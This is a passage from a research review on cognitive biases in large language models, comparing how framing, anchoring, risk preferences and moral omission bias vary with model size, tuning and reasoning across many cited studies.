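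Another problem with the comparison by size is that the researchers treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, but they list no parameter count for it and only an unofficial one for GPT-4. GPT-4o also scored higher on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 88.7 to 86.5. The Llama 3 models are the only pair with published sizes and similar training data.

### What counts as humanlike

Some of the humanlike answers may not be biases. In one preference question, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. The model chooses an urn to draw from, winning $20 if the ball is red, then chooses again, winning $20 if the ball is black. People tend to pick the known urn both times. Expecting few red balls in the unknown urn can't explain both choices, because that urn would then have many black balls.

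All four large models picked the known urn both times in every trial. But a model that assigns equal probability to red and black in the unknown urn has no reason to prefer either urn, so it can pick the known one twice without contradicting itself. The prompt lists the known urn first both times, so a model that picks the first option whenever it is indifferent would look humanlike. Mazeika and colleagues saw similar behavior in GPT-4o, which always answered "A" in close choices.

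The definition of "rational" is also stricter than consistency requires. In the paired gambles, only taking the sure option both times counts as rational. A model that gambles both times counts as "neither", although expected utility theory allows people to like risk. In another question, the model can accept or refuse an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. Refusing counts as humanlike, but the theory also allows a very cautious person to refuse. These rules don't explain why the answers changed between models, but they mean some of the change could be in attitudes to risk.

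### Forecasts and stock charts

Bini and colleagues also gave two longer tasks to the six models that could read charts. One was a forecasting task from an experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues, in which people watched a randomly generated series and predicted its next values. Each value equals the previous one multiplied by a persistence ρ, plus random noise. If ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast of the next is 10. Someone who behaves as if ρ were 0.6 would forecast 30. People typically overestimate persistence, especially when it is low.

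The smaller models also overestimated persistence, while GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the true value. This is better evidence of accuracy than answers to the classic questions, because the researchers generated 600 new series for each experiment and no model could have memorized them. But the models saw the series as pictures, and a model that read charts badly and repeated the last value it could make out would also appear to overestimate persistence.

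The large models weren't always accurate. They overestimated persistence when forecasting five steps ahead, as people do. Telling them what kind of process generated the series also made their one-step forecasts worse, although Afrouzi and colleagues found that this information made no difference to people.

In the other task, each model looked at price charts for 1,000 stocks and decided how much of 1,000 monetary units to invest in each one. Bose and colleagues had found that people invest more when the eye-catching parts of a chart show good returns. They measured this "visual salience" by weighting each day's return by the attention that an algorithm predicts it will attract. Bini and colleagues report that larger models' investments depended more strongly on it. Adding their estimates together gives these coefficients, which would be positive for a model that invests as people do:

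| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | −0.011 | −0.002 |
| Claude | 0.000 | 0.017 |
| Gemini | −0.030 | −0.008 |

Only Claude 3 Opus ended up clearly on the human side of zero. The other two large models moved in the human direction mainly by becoming less averse to eye-catching gains, and GPT's change could be due to chance. The same regressions include a measure of how attractive each stock's past returns would look under prospect theory. Investments depended less on that measure in the larger model of every family, though the drop was clear only for GPT. By that standard, the larger models' investments became slightly less humanlike.

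### Telling a model to be rational

Bini and colleagues tried to reduce the biases by telling the models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility. This raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions, though the increase on belief questions was only weakly significant. Telling the models to act as ordinary retail investors lowered that share by 3.9 points on preference questions and had no clear effect on belief questions.

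More detailed prompts did not improve on the short instruction. On three questions about prospect theory, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility made no significant difference. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 findings, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described, cut rational answers by about 29 points and increased humanlike answers by about 20 points.

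The researchers suggest that too much information hinders the models. The answer format may also have contributed. In the standard prompt, a model gives its choice first, then its confidence, then an explanation of under 50 words. If the four-step prompt kept this format, the models had to choose before they could write out the calculation.

Short warnings worked better in a different setting. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge pairs of answers written by other models. Naming a bias and asking the model to be aware of it reduced the bias. Asking for the answer most people would give had little effect overall, but GPT-3.5 then chose the answer that the prompt called popular in 96% of pairs, up from 52%.

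### Intuitive errors that came and went

An earlier study shows how quickly findings about models' accuracy can go out of date. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) tested OpenAI's models on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, how many days does it take to fill half the cave? The tempting answer is 30, but the correct answer is 59.

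There were 150 such puzzles, plus 50 questions with a false assumption, such as where whales have their gills. To avoid testing the models on items they had already seen, the researchers used new versions of the classic problems. They also gave a random selection to 500 people and excluded 45 who admitted to using a language model or another outside source. The preprint of the study, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, gives these results:

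| | Puzzles: tempting wrong answer | Puzzles: correct | False assumptions: noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (DaVinci-003) | 80% | 5% | 18% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% | 74% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 0% | 96% | 88% |
| People | 55% | 38% | 26% |

Among models released before ChatGPT, larger ones made the human mistake more often. The smallest GPT-3 models made it less than 5% of the time and mostly gave evasive or nonsensical answers. A mid-sized version made it 21% of the time, and the largest versions 70% to 90%. The small models avoided the mistake because they didn't understand the puzzles well enough to make it. A bias can therefore rise with size and then fall, and a study that covers only part of the range will find only one of the two trends.

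Most of ChatGPT's answers to the puzzles included written reasoning, but that doesn't fully explain its accuracy. When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-4 to give only a short answer, it still got 88% of the puzzles right and gave the tempting wrong answer to 10%. Asking DaVinci-003 to use algebra cut its tempting wrong answers from 80% to 29%, but other mistakes replaced many of them, and only 28% of its answers were correct.

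### Preference training, data or memorization

Bini and colleagues conjecture that preferences become more humanlike partly because developers of advanced models rely more on RLHF. They also conjecture that beliefs become more accurate partly because more training data and computation help models identify statistical facts.

Their experiment can't test the RLHF explanation, because all 12 models had gone through RLHF and nobody outside the companies knows how much each one received. Evidence from other studies is mixed. The rise in the certainty score from DaVinci-002 to DaVinci-003 fits the conjecture, but preference training caused no systematic change in Olmo 3's risky choices. It's also not obvious how high ratings for polite, helpful replies would teach a model to prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

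The forecasting task gives some support to the conjecture about data and computation, since larger models did better on new series. But Hagendorff and colleagues doubt that size explains the improvement from DaVinci-003 to ChatGPT. OpenAI made the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT by tuning DaVinci-003 for chat, so the two are probably about the same size. They suggest that improved RLHF or training on similar puzzles could be responsible. If so, post-training made beliefs more accurate, and the split between preferences and beliefs doesn't correspond to the one between RLHF and pretraining.

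Memorization could also produce both trends. Bini and colleagues used famous questions with nearly their original wording. Textbooks give the right answer to the two hospitals question, but when they discuss a choice between gambles, they usually describe what most people choose. A model that remembered more textbooks would therefore look more accurate about beliefs and more humanlike about preferences. The effect of the 1979 summary fits this account, since a description of people's choices made the models choose more like people even though the prompt told them not to.

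The three questions about sample size allow a rough check. Besides the hospitals, one compares the average heights of 25 and 100 men who register at two post offices each day. The other asks whether someone could better guess the majority color in an urn from 9 draws out of 10 beads or 15 draws out of 100, returning each bead after drawing it. All three depend on larger samples being more reliable. These are the shares of correct answers:

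| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Post offices | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Urns | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B each failed one version completely, so their correct answers to the others don't show a general grasp of the principle. These failures don't prove that the models memorized the hospital problem. The urn question has an extra trap, because 9 draws sound like nearly all of a 10-bead urn.

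Memorization also can't explain every answer about preferences. In one pair of questions from the 1979 paper, people choose between a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $5,000 and a sure gain of $5, then between the same amounts as losses. They tend to gamble for the gain but accept the sure loss. None of the four large models ever gave this pair of answers, although it is as well documented as the others.

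Training on similar problems could help even when the exact wording is new. In a study by Hagendorff and colleagues, DaVinci-003 solved only 2% of one type of puzzle, but 92% after seeing two solved examples. Models can solve that type by repeating a number from the question, so this is a shortcut rather than better reasoning. The researchers think training on similar problems is less likely to explain the results on questions with false assumptions, because those questions have little in common with each other.

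### Evidence from other and newer models

The models that Bini and colleagues tested date from 2022 to 2024, and results from other models are more mixed. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on a card puzzle about checking a rule, in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models beat people in every case except ChatGPT in Russian. But on questions about word frequency, they showed signs of the availability heuristic, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Those questions also have correct answers, so the models' accuracy on the card puzzle didn't extend to all beliefs.

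Two 2026 results go against the trends more directly. In Pilli and Nallur's experiment, GPT-5 reproduced people's framing effects and status quo bias less often than GPT-4.1 did. If the preference trend held, the newer model should have been more humanlike, although the models were playing particular participants rather than choosing for themselves. In the second result, both the base and tuned versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B failed to identify most of the unsound research proposals they judged, which is a mistake about quality rather than a difference in taste.

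Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which the answer format used by Bini and colleagues discouraged. In that study, models that described their reasoning as analytical were about 40 percentage points more likely to answer preference questions rationally. The models gave that description after choosing, so it may reflect the answer rather than how they reached it. If reasoning does make answers to these questions more rational, a larger, newer model that reasons first could be less humanlike about preferences than Claude 3 Opus or Gemini 1.5 Pro.

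## Whether framing and anchoring follow the general pattern

Direct tests of framing and anchoring don't confirm the pattern Bini and colleagues found, in which larger models answered more like people on questions of preference and more correctly on questions of belief. If that pattern holds generally, framing effects on choices between gambles should grow with model size, and anchoring, which distorts estimates of facts, should fade. But framing effects vary so much from test to test that even their direction is unsettled, and anchoring persists in recent models.

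The idea that framing and anchoring both grow with tuning also has little direct support. *Instructed to Bias*, the best-known evidence that tuning adds human biases, tested neither. Later papers cite it in general terms that a reader could easily take to include framing. For example, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *CogBias* that *Instructed to Bias* showed instruction tuning amplifying "certain biases". They credit tests of framing and anchoring to Echterhoff and colleagues.

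### Lives saved and lives lost

Early tests found framing effects similar to those in people. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) gave GPT-3 variations on Tversky and Kahneman's problem about 600 people with a deadly disease. In one setting, GPT-3 chose the gamble 11.3% of the time when the options described lives saved and 60.0% when they described deaths. In the original experiment, 28% of people chose the gamble under the first wording and 78% under the second. But when the gamble had a high chance of saving everyone, GPT-3 usually chose it under either wording.

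*Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) had ChatGPT and people rate a medicine's effectiveness from 1 to 7. ChatGPT answered 5 in all 11 trials when the description was positive and 4 in all 11 when it was negative. People's averages were 5.2 and 4.6. ChatGPT's gap looks larger, but because it repeated the same whole number within each condition, its gap couldn't fall between zero and one, as people's did. The comparison also covers only one question.

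More recent models can still show the framing effect. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether extra facts would reduce it. Six models and a group of students faced a risky choice. Before choosing, the models could open either no information cards or up to two, three or four of seven. Like people, the models chose the safe option more often when its description mentioned lives saved.

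Reading cards shrank the gap between the two wordings in most models but rarely removed it. In the main comparison, the gap was within 10 percentage points in only 2 of the 18 combinations of six models and three card limits. Framing still swayed the model in 10 combinations, and the other 6 were inconclusive. Two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points. The number of combinations within 10 points depends on how the researchers weight the versions of the task, and it rose to 6 in a pooled comparison that gave four versions triple weight. The researchers also cite Ge and colleagues (2026), who found reasoning models largely insensitive to gain and loss wording.

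A model may also show a framing effect because it recognizes the experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with and without a label naming the effect. Without the label, the model almost always chose the sure option under both wordings, so there was almost no effect. With the label, it chose the sure option 99.4% of the time under gain wording and 37.5% under loss wording. This difference of 61.9 percentage points is larger than the 50 points in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment.

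The effect was larger still, 0.787, in an invented non-medical scenario. A model that was only repeating the famous textbook percentages should have shown a larger effect on the original problem. The researchers think the model may have learned how framing effects work in general, but they can't rule out that it simply inferred from the label that it was being tested. They used one pair of scenarios in each domain, with about 160 answers per condition. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about tests that use famous problems, because a model could reproduce a bias described in its training data without showing it in ordinary decisions.

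### A vote in two wordings

The framing test with the most models, *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), gave 82 models from 11 families a single decision. In an imaginary vote, everyone alive must choose A or B. In one wording, anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if fewer than half of people choose B. In the other, anyone who chooses B dies if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. Each model answered each version 20 times.

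The models chose B in 4.3% of trials under the first wording and 68.8% under the second. Without refusals and unclear answers, the shares were 4.5% and 76.5%, so those responses don't explain the gap.

A preference for the first option doesn't explain it either, because A came first in both versions. Such preferences can be strong. Huang and colleagues gave three tuned models survey questions from BiasMonkey, a dataset from Tjuatja and colleagues' 2024 study of response biases, and the models chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time. Choosing at random would give about 37%.

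Wang and Zhang describe the two wordings as logically equivalent, and they almost are. They differ if exactly half of people choose B, and only the first explicitly promises that people who choose A will survive. Unlike the outcome in the disease problem, the danger of choosing B also depends on what everyone else chooses. If the second wording makes cooperation sound like the obvious choice, a voter could reasonably expect more people to choose B, which would make B safer. Some of the change in answers could therefore come from different expectations about other voters.

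The families varied widely. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the three DeepSeek models moved only from 25% to 35%, which could be chance. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning and RLHF may make models cautious, but they acknowledge that their comparison can't test this. They also had no human participants, so we can't tell whether the 64.5-point gap is larger or smaller than the gap among people.

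Wang and Zhang also split the answers by whether the model's visible reasoning was on:

| Visible reasoning | Chose B, first wording | Chose B, second wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 5.4% | 81.1% | 75.7 points |
| On | 0.3% | 25.4% | 25.1 points |

The gap was much smaller for models that used reasoning, mainly because they usually chose the guaranteed survival of A under both wordings. But the two rows contain different mixes of models, so something other than reasoning could explain the difference.

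### Framing in the opposite direction

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, all seven models showed a framing effect in the opposite direction to the one seen in people. The models came from four families and included GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5. The test used five framing scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark of management decisions, and each model answered the control and treatment versions ten times.

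The score is the difference between the average answers to the two versions, divided by the length of the answer scale. The average framing score was −0.336 (95% confidence interval −0.403 to −0.245). On an 11-option scale, that is a shift of about 3.4 options, opposite to the expected direction. A score of zero would mean the wording had no effect, so the wording strongly affected these models.

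One explanation in the paper is that heavy preference tuning reduced the human bias and then reversed it. This is possible, but the study included no base models and no versions of a model from different stages of training. It also had no human participants, and relied on the benchmark to specify which direction counts as human in each scenario.

No model leaned toward the human answer, whereas one might expect some to if the result were due to chance in the choice of scenarios. But a mistake in the direction assigned to a scenario, or in reversing its answer scale, would also flip the sign for every model. Malberg and colleagues reported biases in the human direction on the same benchmark, though they tested older models and scored single answers instead of averages of ten. The simplest check would be to give the same five scenarios to a group of people.

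In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, longer reasoning did not reliably change the framing score. The study covered a limited range of reasoning lengths, since GPT-5.1 wrote only about 117 tokens of reasoning per answer whenever its reasoning was on, whatever limit the researchers requested. In the vote, answers with reasoning had a smaller framing gap, but they came from a different set of models than the answers without reasoning. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each with reasoning on and off, which is better evidence about the effect of reasoning itself.

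### Reviews with an added clause

The study with the most human data defines framing more broadly. In *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025) built a dataset called WildFrame from 1,000 clearly positive or negative statements in Amazon reviews. They had GPT-4 add a clause with the opposite sentiment to each statement, as in "I love it! But it's too expensive". Five people and eleven tuned models then judged whether each result was positive or negative overall.

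The researchers correlated each model's judgments with the share of people whose judgment followed the added clause. GPT-3.5 (0.52) and GPT-4o (0.57) matched people least closely, and GPT-5-mini (0.61) was about level with some small open models. People and every model except GPT-4o were swayed more often by a positive clause added to a complaint than by a negative clause added to praise.

These results are weak evidence about judgment bias because the added clause contains new information. A high price is a good reason to think less of a product, so a reader who changes their mind hasn't made a mistake. The correlation is closer to a measure of fit to human choices. It shows that the GPT models weigh mixed evidence less like people do, but not that they are less prone to framing effects.

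In some of the disagreements, people and GPT-5-mini weighed the positive and negative parts of a text differently. GPT-5-mini sometimes judged a review negative when it included a complaint about price or size, even though all five people still considered it positive. People sometimes judged a statement about childhood abuse positive overall if it ended with a clause about resilience and growth, but GPT-5-mini didn't.

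The correlation rose with each newer GPT model, whereas Pilli and Nallur found that GPT-5 reproduced people's biases less often than GPT-4.1. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies measured different things and three models of different sizes can't establish a reliable trend. Larger Llama and Mistral models matched people better than smaller ones, but the smaller Gemma model matched them better than the larger one.

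### Framing problems with a right answer

Size does seem to help when a framing problem has a right answer. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models, but no human participants, on eight biases. They used 220 scenario templates that psychologists helped to write, including 30 on framing and 40 on anchoring. They filled in each template 25 ways and wrote each result at five levels of detail, producing 27,500 prompts.

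In one example of framing, a patient chooses between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon is better, because 89% of that surgeon's patients survive, but the second sounds better, so choosing the second counts as biased.

In the Qwen2.5 family, models with up to 14 billion parameters gave the biased answer on 63% to 87% of framing prompts. The 32-billion-parameter model did so on 40% and the 72-billion-parameter model on 44%. Across all the models, size explained about 12% of the variation in framing scores.

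The score is the share of biased answers, with no baseline from control prompts subtracted. A small model that can't convert an 11% mortality rate into an 89% survival rate will often choose the wrong surgeon, and that mistake counts as a framing effect. A control prompt that gave both rates as survival would show how often the model fails for other reasons. Larger models may therefore score better largely because they are better at arithmetic and reading.

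That would also explain why reasoning training helped so much. Whether a model had this training explained about 21% of the variation in framing scores, a larger share than for any other bias in the study. A model that works through the surgeon problem step by step can easily put both rates in the same terms. The disease problem has no such calculation to do, as the options have the same expected number of deaths.

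Knipper and colleagues' counting method could also hide a reversal. As *The Long Road to the Same Answer* points out, the method treats an answer that goes against the human bias as unbiased, so a model that strongly overcorrects looks resistant to framing.

The paper reports bias-consistent behavior in "17.8–57.3% of instances", and its abstract adds that models above 32 billion parameters can reduce bias in 39.5% of cases. The two ends of the range are averages across the eight biases, 17.8% for the least biased model (o4-mini) and 57.3% for the most biased (Qwen2.5 0.5B). They differ by exactly 39.5 percentage points, and the paper's conclusion describes the figure as a reduction of "up to 39.5%".

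The 39.5 figure is most likely the gap in percentage points between the best and worst models, not a count of cases in which size helped. It also isn't a comparison of models above and below 32 billion parameters. OpenAI hasn't published the size of o4-mini, which is also a reasoning model, so the gap may be due as much to training as to size. In the rest of the paper, most of the improvement occurs below 32 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion parameters both averaged 30.6% biased answers.

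None of these framing studies compares a base model with its tuned version, so there is no direct evidence that tuning increases framing effects. Larger models and models with reasoning training make fewer mistakes when one wording hides the better option. For choices between equivalent gambles, Bini and colleagues would expect larger models to be more humanlike. The results there range from strong humanlike framing effects to no effect to a reversed effect, and they seem to depend more on the task and the model family than on size.

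### Anchoring before and after tuning

At least one study has compared anchoring in base and tuned models. In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) tested a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a distilled model from each of two families, Llama (8 billion parameters) and Qwen (7 billion). The distilled models were trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

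The researchers used 50 factual questions from a database of anchoring experiments on people, but did not compare the models with those people. They asked each question with no number before it, after a low number, and after a high number. For example, they told a model that a slot machine had stopped on 64, or on 79, then asked how old Gandhi was when he died. The slot machine's number is irrelevant to Gandhi's age, so this is a purer test of anchoring than one in which the number could be a hint.

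They measured the probability that a model gave to each of nine possible answers, with and without the anchor, and added up the changes:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{9} |p_i - q_i|$$

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the probability of answer i without the anchor, and q<sub>i</sub> is its probability with the anchor. Suppose a model gives 74 a probability of 0.5 and 78 a probability of 0.3. After a high anchor, both become 0.4, and the other probabilities stay the same. The shift is (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1, so a tenth of the total probability has moved from 74 to 78.

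Models shifted less on questions where they had been more confident before seeing the anchor. Once Owusu and Feldman accounted for confidence, accuracy made no detectable difference, so models shifted about as little when they were confidently wrong as when they were confidently right. The main results were the same with 99 questions. People are also more affected by anchors when they are less certain, according to an experiment by Jacowitz and Kahneman that the paper cites.

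We should expect anchoring to fade as models learn more only if the added knowledge also makes them more confident. Binz and colleagues' results suggest that post-training can make models overconfident, which could reduce anchoring without improving their estimates.

Owusu and Feldman conclude that post-training strengthens the link between confidence and resistance. Their results for individual models are less clear. Each figure below is the change in shift when a model's confidence rises by one standard deviation, so a more negative number means a stronger link:

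| Family | Base | Instruction-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.055 | −0.053 | −0.066 |
| Qwen | −0.023 | −0.084 | −0.017 |

Instruction tuning made the link much stronger in Qwen and left it almost unchanged in Llama. The distilled Qwen model had the weakest link, but it was built from a math-specialized version of Qwen, so it isn't a tuned copy of the base model in the table. When the researchers combined all the models, the link looked negligible among base models. They suggest this may be because the two base models express confidence on different scales. If so, tuning may mostly make confidence more comparable between models.

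The direction of the shifts is a better measure of anchoring than the strength of the link. In base models, at least 92% of the shifts were toward the anchor, whether it was high or low. In instruction-tuned models, 78% to 86% were toward the anchor when it was high, but only 50% to 64% when it was low. At 50%, a model is as likely to move away from the anchor as toward it. So instruction tuning reduced a human bias by making the pull of low anchors less reliable.

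Repetition could explain part of the base models' reliable shift. In the Gandhi example, both anchors were among the nine possible answers. A model that tends to repeat numbers from earlier in the text would give those two answers more probability, even if its estimate of Gandhi's age hadn't changed. Using anchors that weren't possible answers would show how much of the shift remains without this repetition.

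### Anchoring with more size and reasoning

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* found anchoring in the human direction in all seven of its models. The average score was +0.163, or about 1.6 options on an 11-option scale, and individual models scored from 0.11 to 0.20. Of the six biases it tested, only anchoring clearly ran in the human direction. As with framing, the study tested anchoring with only five scenarios and no human participants, so it doesn't show whether the models anchor more or less than people do.

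Reasoning for longer did not reliably reduce the effect. The best test came from Claude Haiku 4.5, whose average reasoning rose from zero to 620 tokens as the researchers raised the limit. Telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered the average score on all five scenarios, but only by 0.015, about a tenth of the effect. With so few scenarios, that reduction could be due to chance.

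The 45-model study also found that reasoning training made no detectable difference to anchoring. The contrast with framing is easiest to see by comparing ordinary models with models of the same family and size that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. These are the shares of biased answers that Knipper and colleagues recorded:

| Family and size | Framing, ordinary | Framing, reasoning | Anchoring, ordinary | Anchoring, reasoning |
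|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 14 billion | 63.5% | 17.4% | 29.7% | 31.0% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 39.8% | 13.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 58.5% | 29.5% | 45.8% | 44.9% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 30.3% | 28.3% | 35.0% | 37.6% |

Framing mistakes fell sharply in three of the four pairs, while anchoring barely changed in any. A model can work out by reasoning that an 11% mortality rate means 89% survival, but not a fact it hasn't learned. If it can't reliably recall Florida's population, it may still start from whatever number is in the prompt.

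Model size had a small effect on anchoring in the same study, explaining about 2% of the variation. The share of biased answers fell from 44% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 24% in the largest. In other families, the smallest model had a lower share than larger ones. The share was 35% for Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters and 39% with 12 billion, and 36% for Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 47% with 3 billion.

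The lack of control prompts is a problem for these figures too. One prompt contains the statement that 130,000 people traveled on Florida's interstates, followed by a question about how many people live in the state. Any answer in the hundreds of thousands counts as anchored, even if the model would have given the same answer without the number. A very small model might also avoid the "anchored" answer because it didn't take in the number, much as the smallest GPT-3 models avoided the tempting answers to Hagendorff and colleagues' puzzles.

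Huang and colleagues also tested anchoring, in GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, but their main score combines it with base-rate neglect, sunk costs and status quo bias. The average shift on that score was negative in all three models, from −2.7 to −7.7 percentage points. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* found that anchoring and framing moved in opposite directions on the same benchmark, so an average over several biases can't show what happened to anchoring.

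Anchoring therefore looks more stable than framing. It appears in base, tuned and reasoning models, and it generally shifts their answers in the same direction as it does people's. In some model families, larger models are slightly less susceptible, while longer reasoning has made no clear difference. In the one comparison of base and tuned models, the base models already had the bias and moved toward the anchor more reliably than the tuned ones, so there is no sign that instruction tuning creates it. That comparison covers only two families of small models and doesn't isolate preference training, so whether training on human ratings strengthens anchoring remains untested.

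## Moral and value-laden questions compared with human answers

Most of the recent framing and anchoring tests had no human participants and dealt with gambles, management decisions or facts. Moral judgments have their own biases, and the best known is omission bias. *Action and inaction in moral judgments and decisions* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) defines it as a preference for harm caused by omissions over harm caused by actions. The study repeated a classic 1991 experiment, this time with 313 people, and found the effect again.

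Moral dilemmas usually have no agreed right answer, but a person or model can still give contradictory answers to them. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, looked for such contradictions by giving people and language models the same dilemmas in different wordings.

### Doing nothing and saying "no"

In the first study, 285 people from a representative US sample and four chat models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct) answered 22 questions. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, and nine were collective action problems, such as whether to save water in a drought. In *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, an article for the news site PsyPost, Dolan (2025) reports that the models endorsed doing nothing in the dilemmas more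 often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

A second study, with 474 people, found that models also tend to answer no to a question even when rewording it reverses what that answer advises. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates this with a case in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. A typical model answers no to "Do you leave the meeting to go and help?", which means you should stay, but it also answers no to "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?", which means you should leave.

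This yes-no bias is easy to confuse with omission bias, because "no" often means doing nothing. To separate them, a test has to vary both the question and the option that counts as doing nothing. The table adds a version in which the meeting hasn't started and you are already with your roommate. One imaginary model always says "no", and the other always leaves things as they are:

| Situation | Question | Always says "no" | Always leaves things as they are |
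|---|---|---|---|
| In the meeting | Do you leave to help? | No (doesn't help) | No (doesn't help) |
| In the meeting | Do you stay in the meeting? | No (helps) | Yes (doesn't help) |
| With your roommate | Do you leave for the meeting? | No (helps) | No (helps) |
| With your roommate | Do you stay and help? | No (doesn't help) | Yes (helps) |

In a third study, Cheung and colleagues gave 491 people and the models everyday dilemmas adapted from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. According to 404 Media, the difference between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models. The bias toward "no" may not affect every model, since an earlier preprint of the study, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists GPT-4o as an exception.

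On questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. The models probably lean toward both altruism and inaction, which would cancel out when helping requires action and reinforce each other when it doesn't. Asking only about cases where helping required action would have made the models seem as altruistic as people.

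### The same model with and without chatbot tuning

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the version tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which Binz's team had trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot showed strong omission and yes-no biases, but the other two did not. The researchers conclude that the biases probably come from tuning for chatbot use.

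This is the most direct evidence that tuning adds a bias to moral judgments. But the base model, like DaVinci, may have scored low on bias without judging well, for example by giving "yes" and "no" about equal probability on every question. Centaur is a better control because its extra training taught it to respond to experimental questions. Its results suggest that the biases depend on what a model is trained to do, not just on whether it receives further training.

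People have an omission bias, but tuning on chatbot data made the chatbot's stronger than theirs. Tuning also made the chatbot less like people in its yes-no bias, since they have little or none. Both changes would lower its score in a test of fit to human choices, which is consistent with Binz and colleagues' finding that post-training makes models worse at predicting people.

The comparison covers one model family and treats chatbot tuning as a single step. Maier, one of the three researchers, told Dolan that collecting people's ratings of responses isn't enough to detect or avoid such biases. That may be true, but the experiment can't show whether the ratings caused the biases. In OLMo 3.1, a preference for harmless options rose sharply during preference training. A similar test of omission bias after each training stage would show whether it arises at the same point.

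### Larger models

In some comparisons with people, larger models have more humanlike moral preferences. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* asked 52 models whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. It compared the models with people on nine preferences, including sparing more people and keeping the car on its course. Closed models and open models with more than 10 billion parameters came relatively close to human preferences.

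Models whose average preferences are close to those of humans may still be strongly affected by wording. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' moral judgments. They argue that earlier conclusions about those judgments can't be upheld because the way the options were presented had biased the results.

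The best comparison of omission bias across model sizes is *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has no human participants. Lee and colleagues wrote 218 dilemmas in two versions each. In one dilemma, you have hit a deer with your car and it is suffering. In the first version, your friend will put it down if you tell them to. In the second, your friend is about to put it down unless you stop them. A model that says "no" in both versions lets the deer suffer in the first and die quickly in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, and they count a pair of answers as consistent if both favor the same outcome.

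| Family and sizes in billions | "No" to both, smaller model | "No" to both, larger model | Consistent, smaller model | Consistent, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12 and 27) | 55.0% | 29.8% | 44.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 and 70) | 49.1% | 11.0% | 45.9% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5 (9 and 27) | 27.4% | 16.5% | 64.2% | 82.1% |

Random answers would produce "no" to both 25% of the time and consistent pairs 50% of the time, so two of the smaller models were less consistent than chance. The larger model did better in every family. It answered "no" to both less often, and nearly all of that difference became consistent pairs rather than "yes" to both. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of "no" to both (6.3%) but said "yes" to both in 22.7% of pairs.

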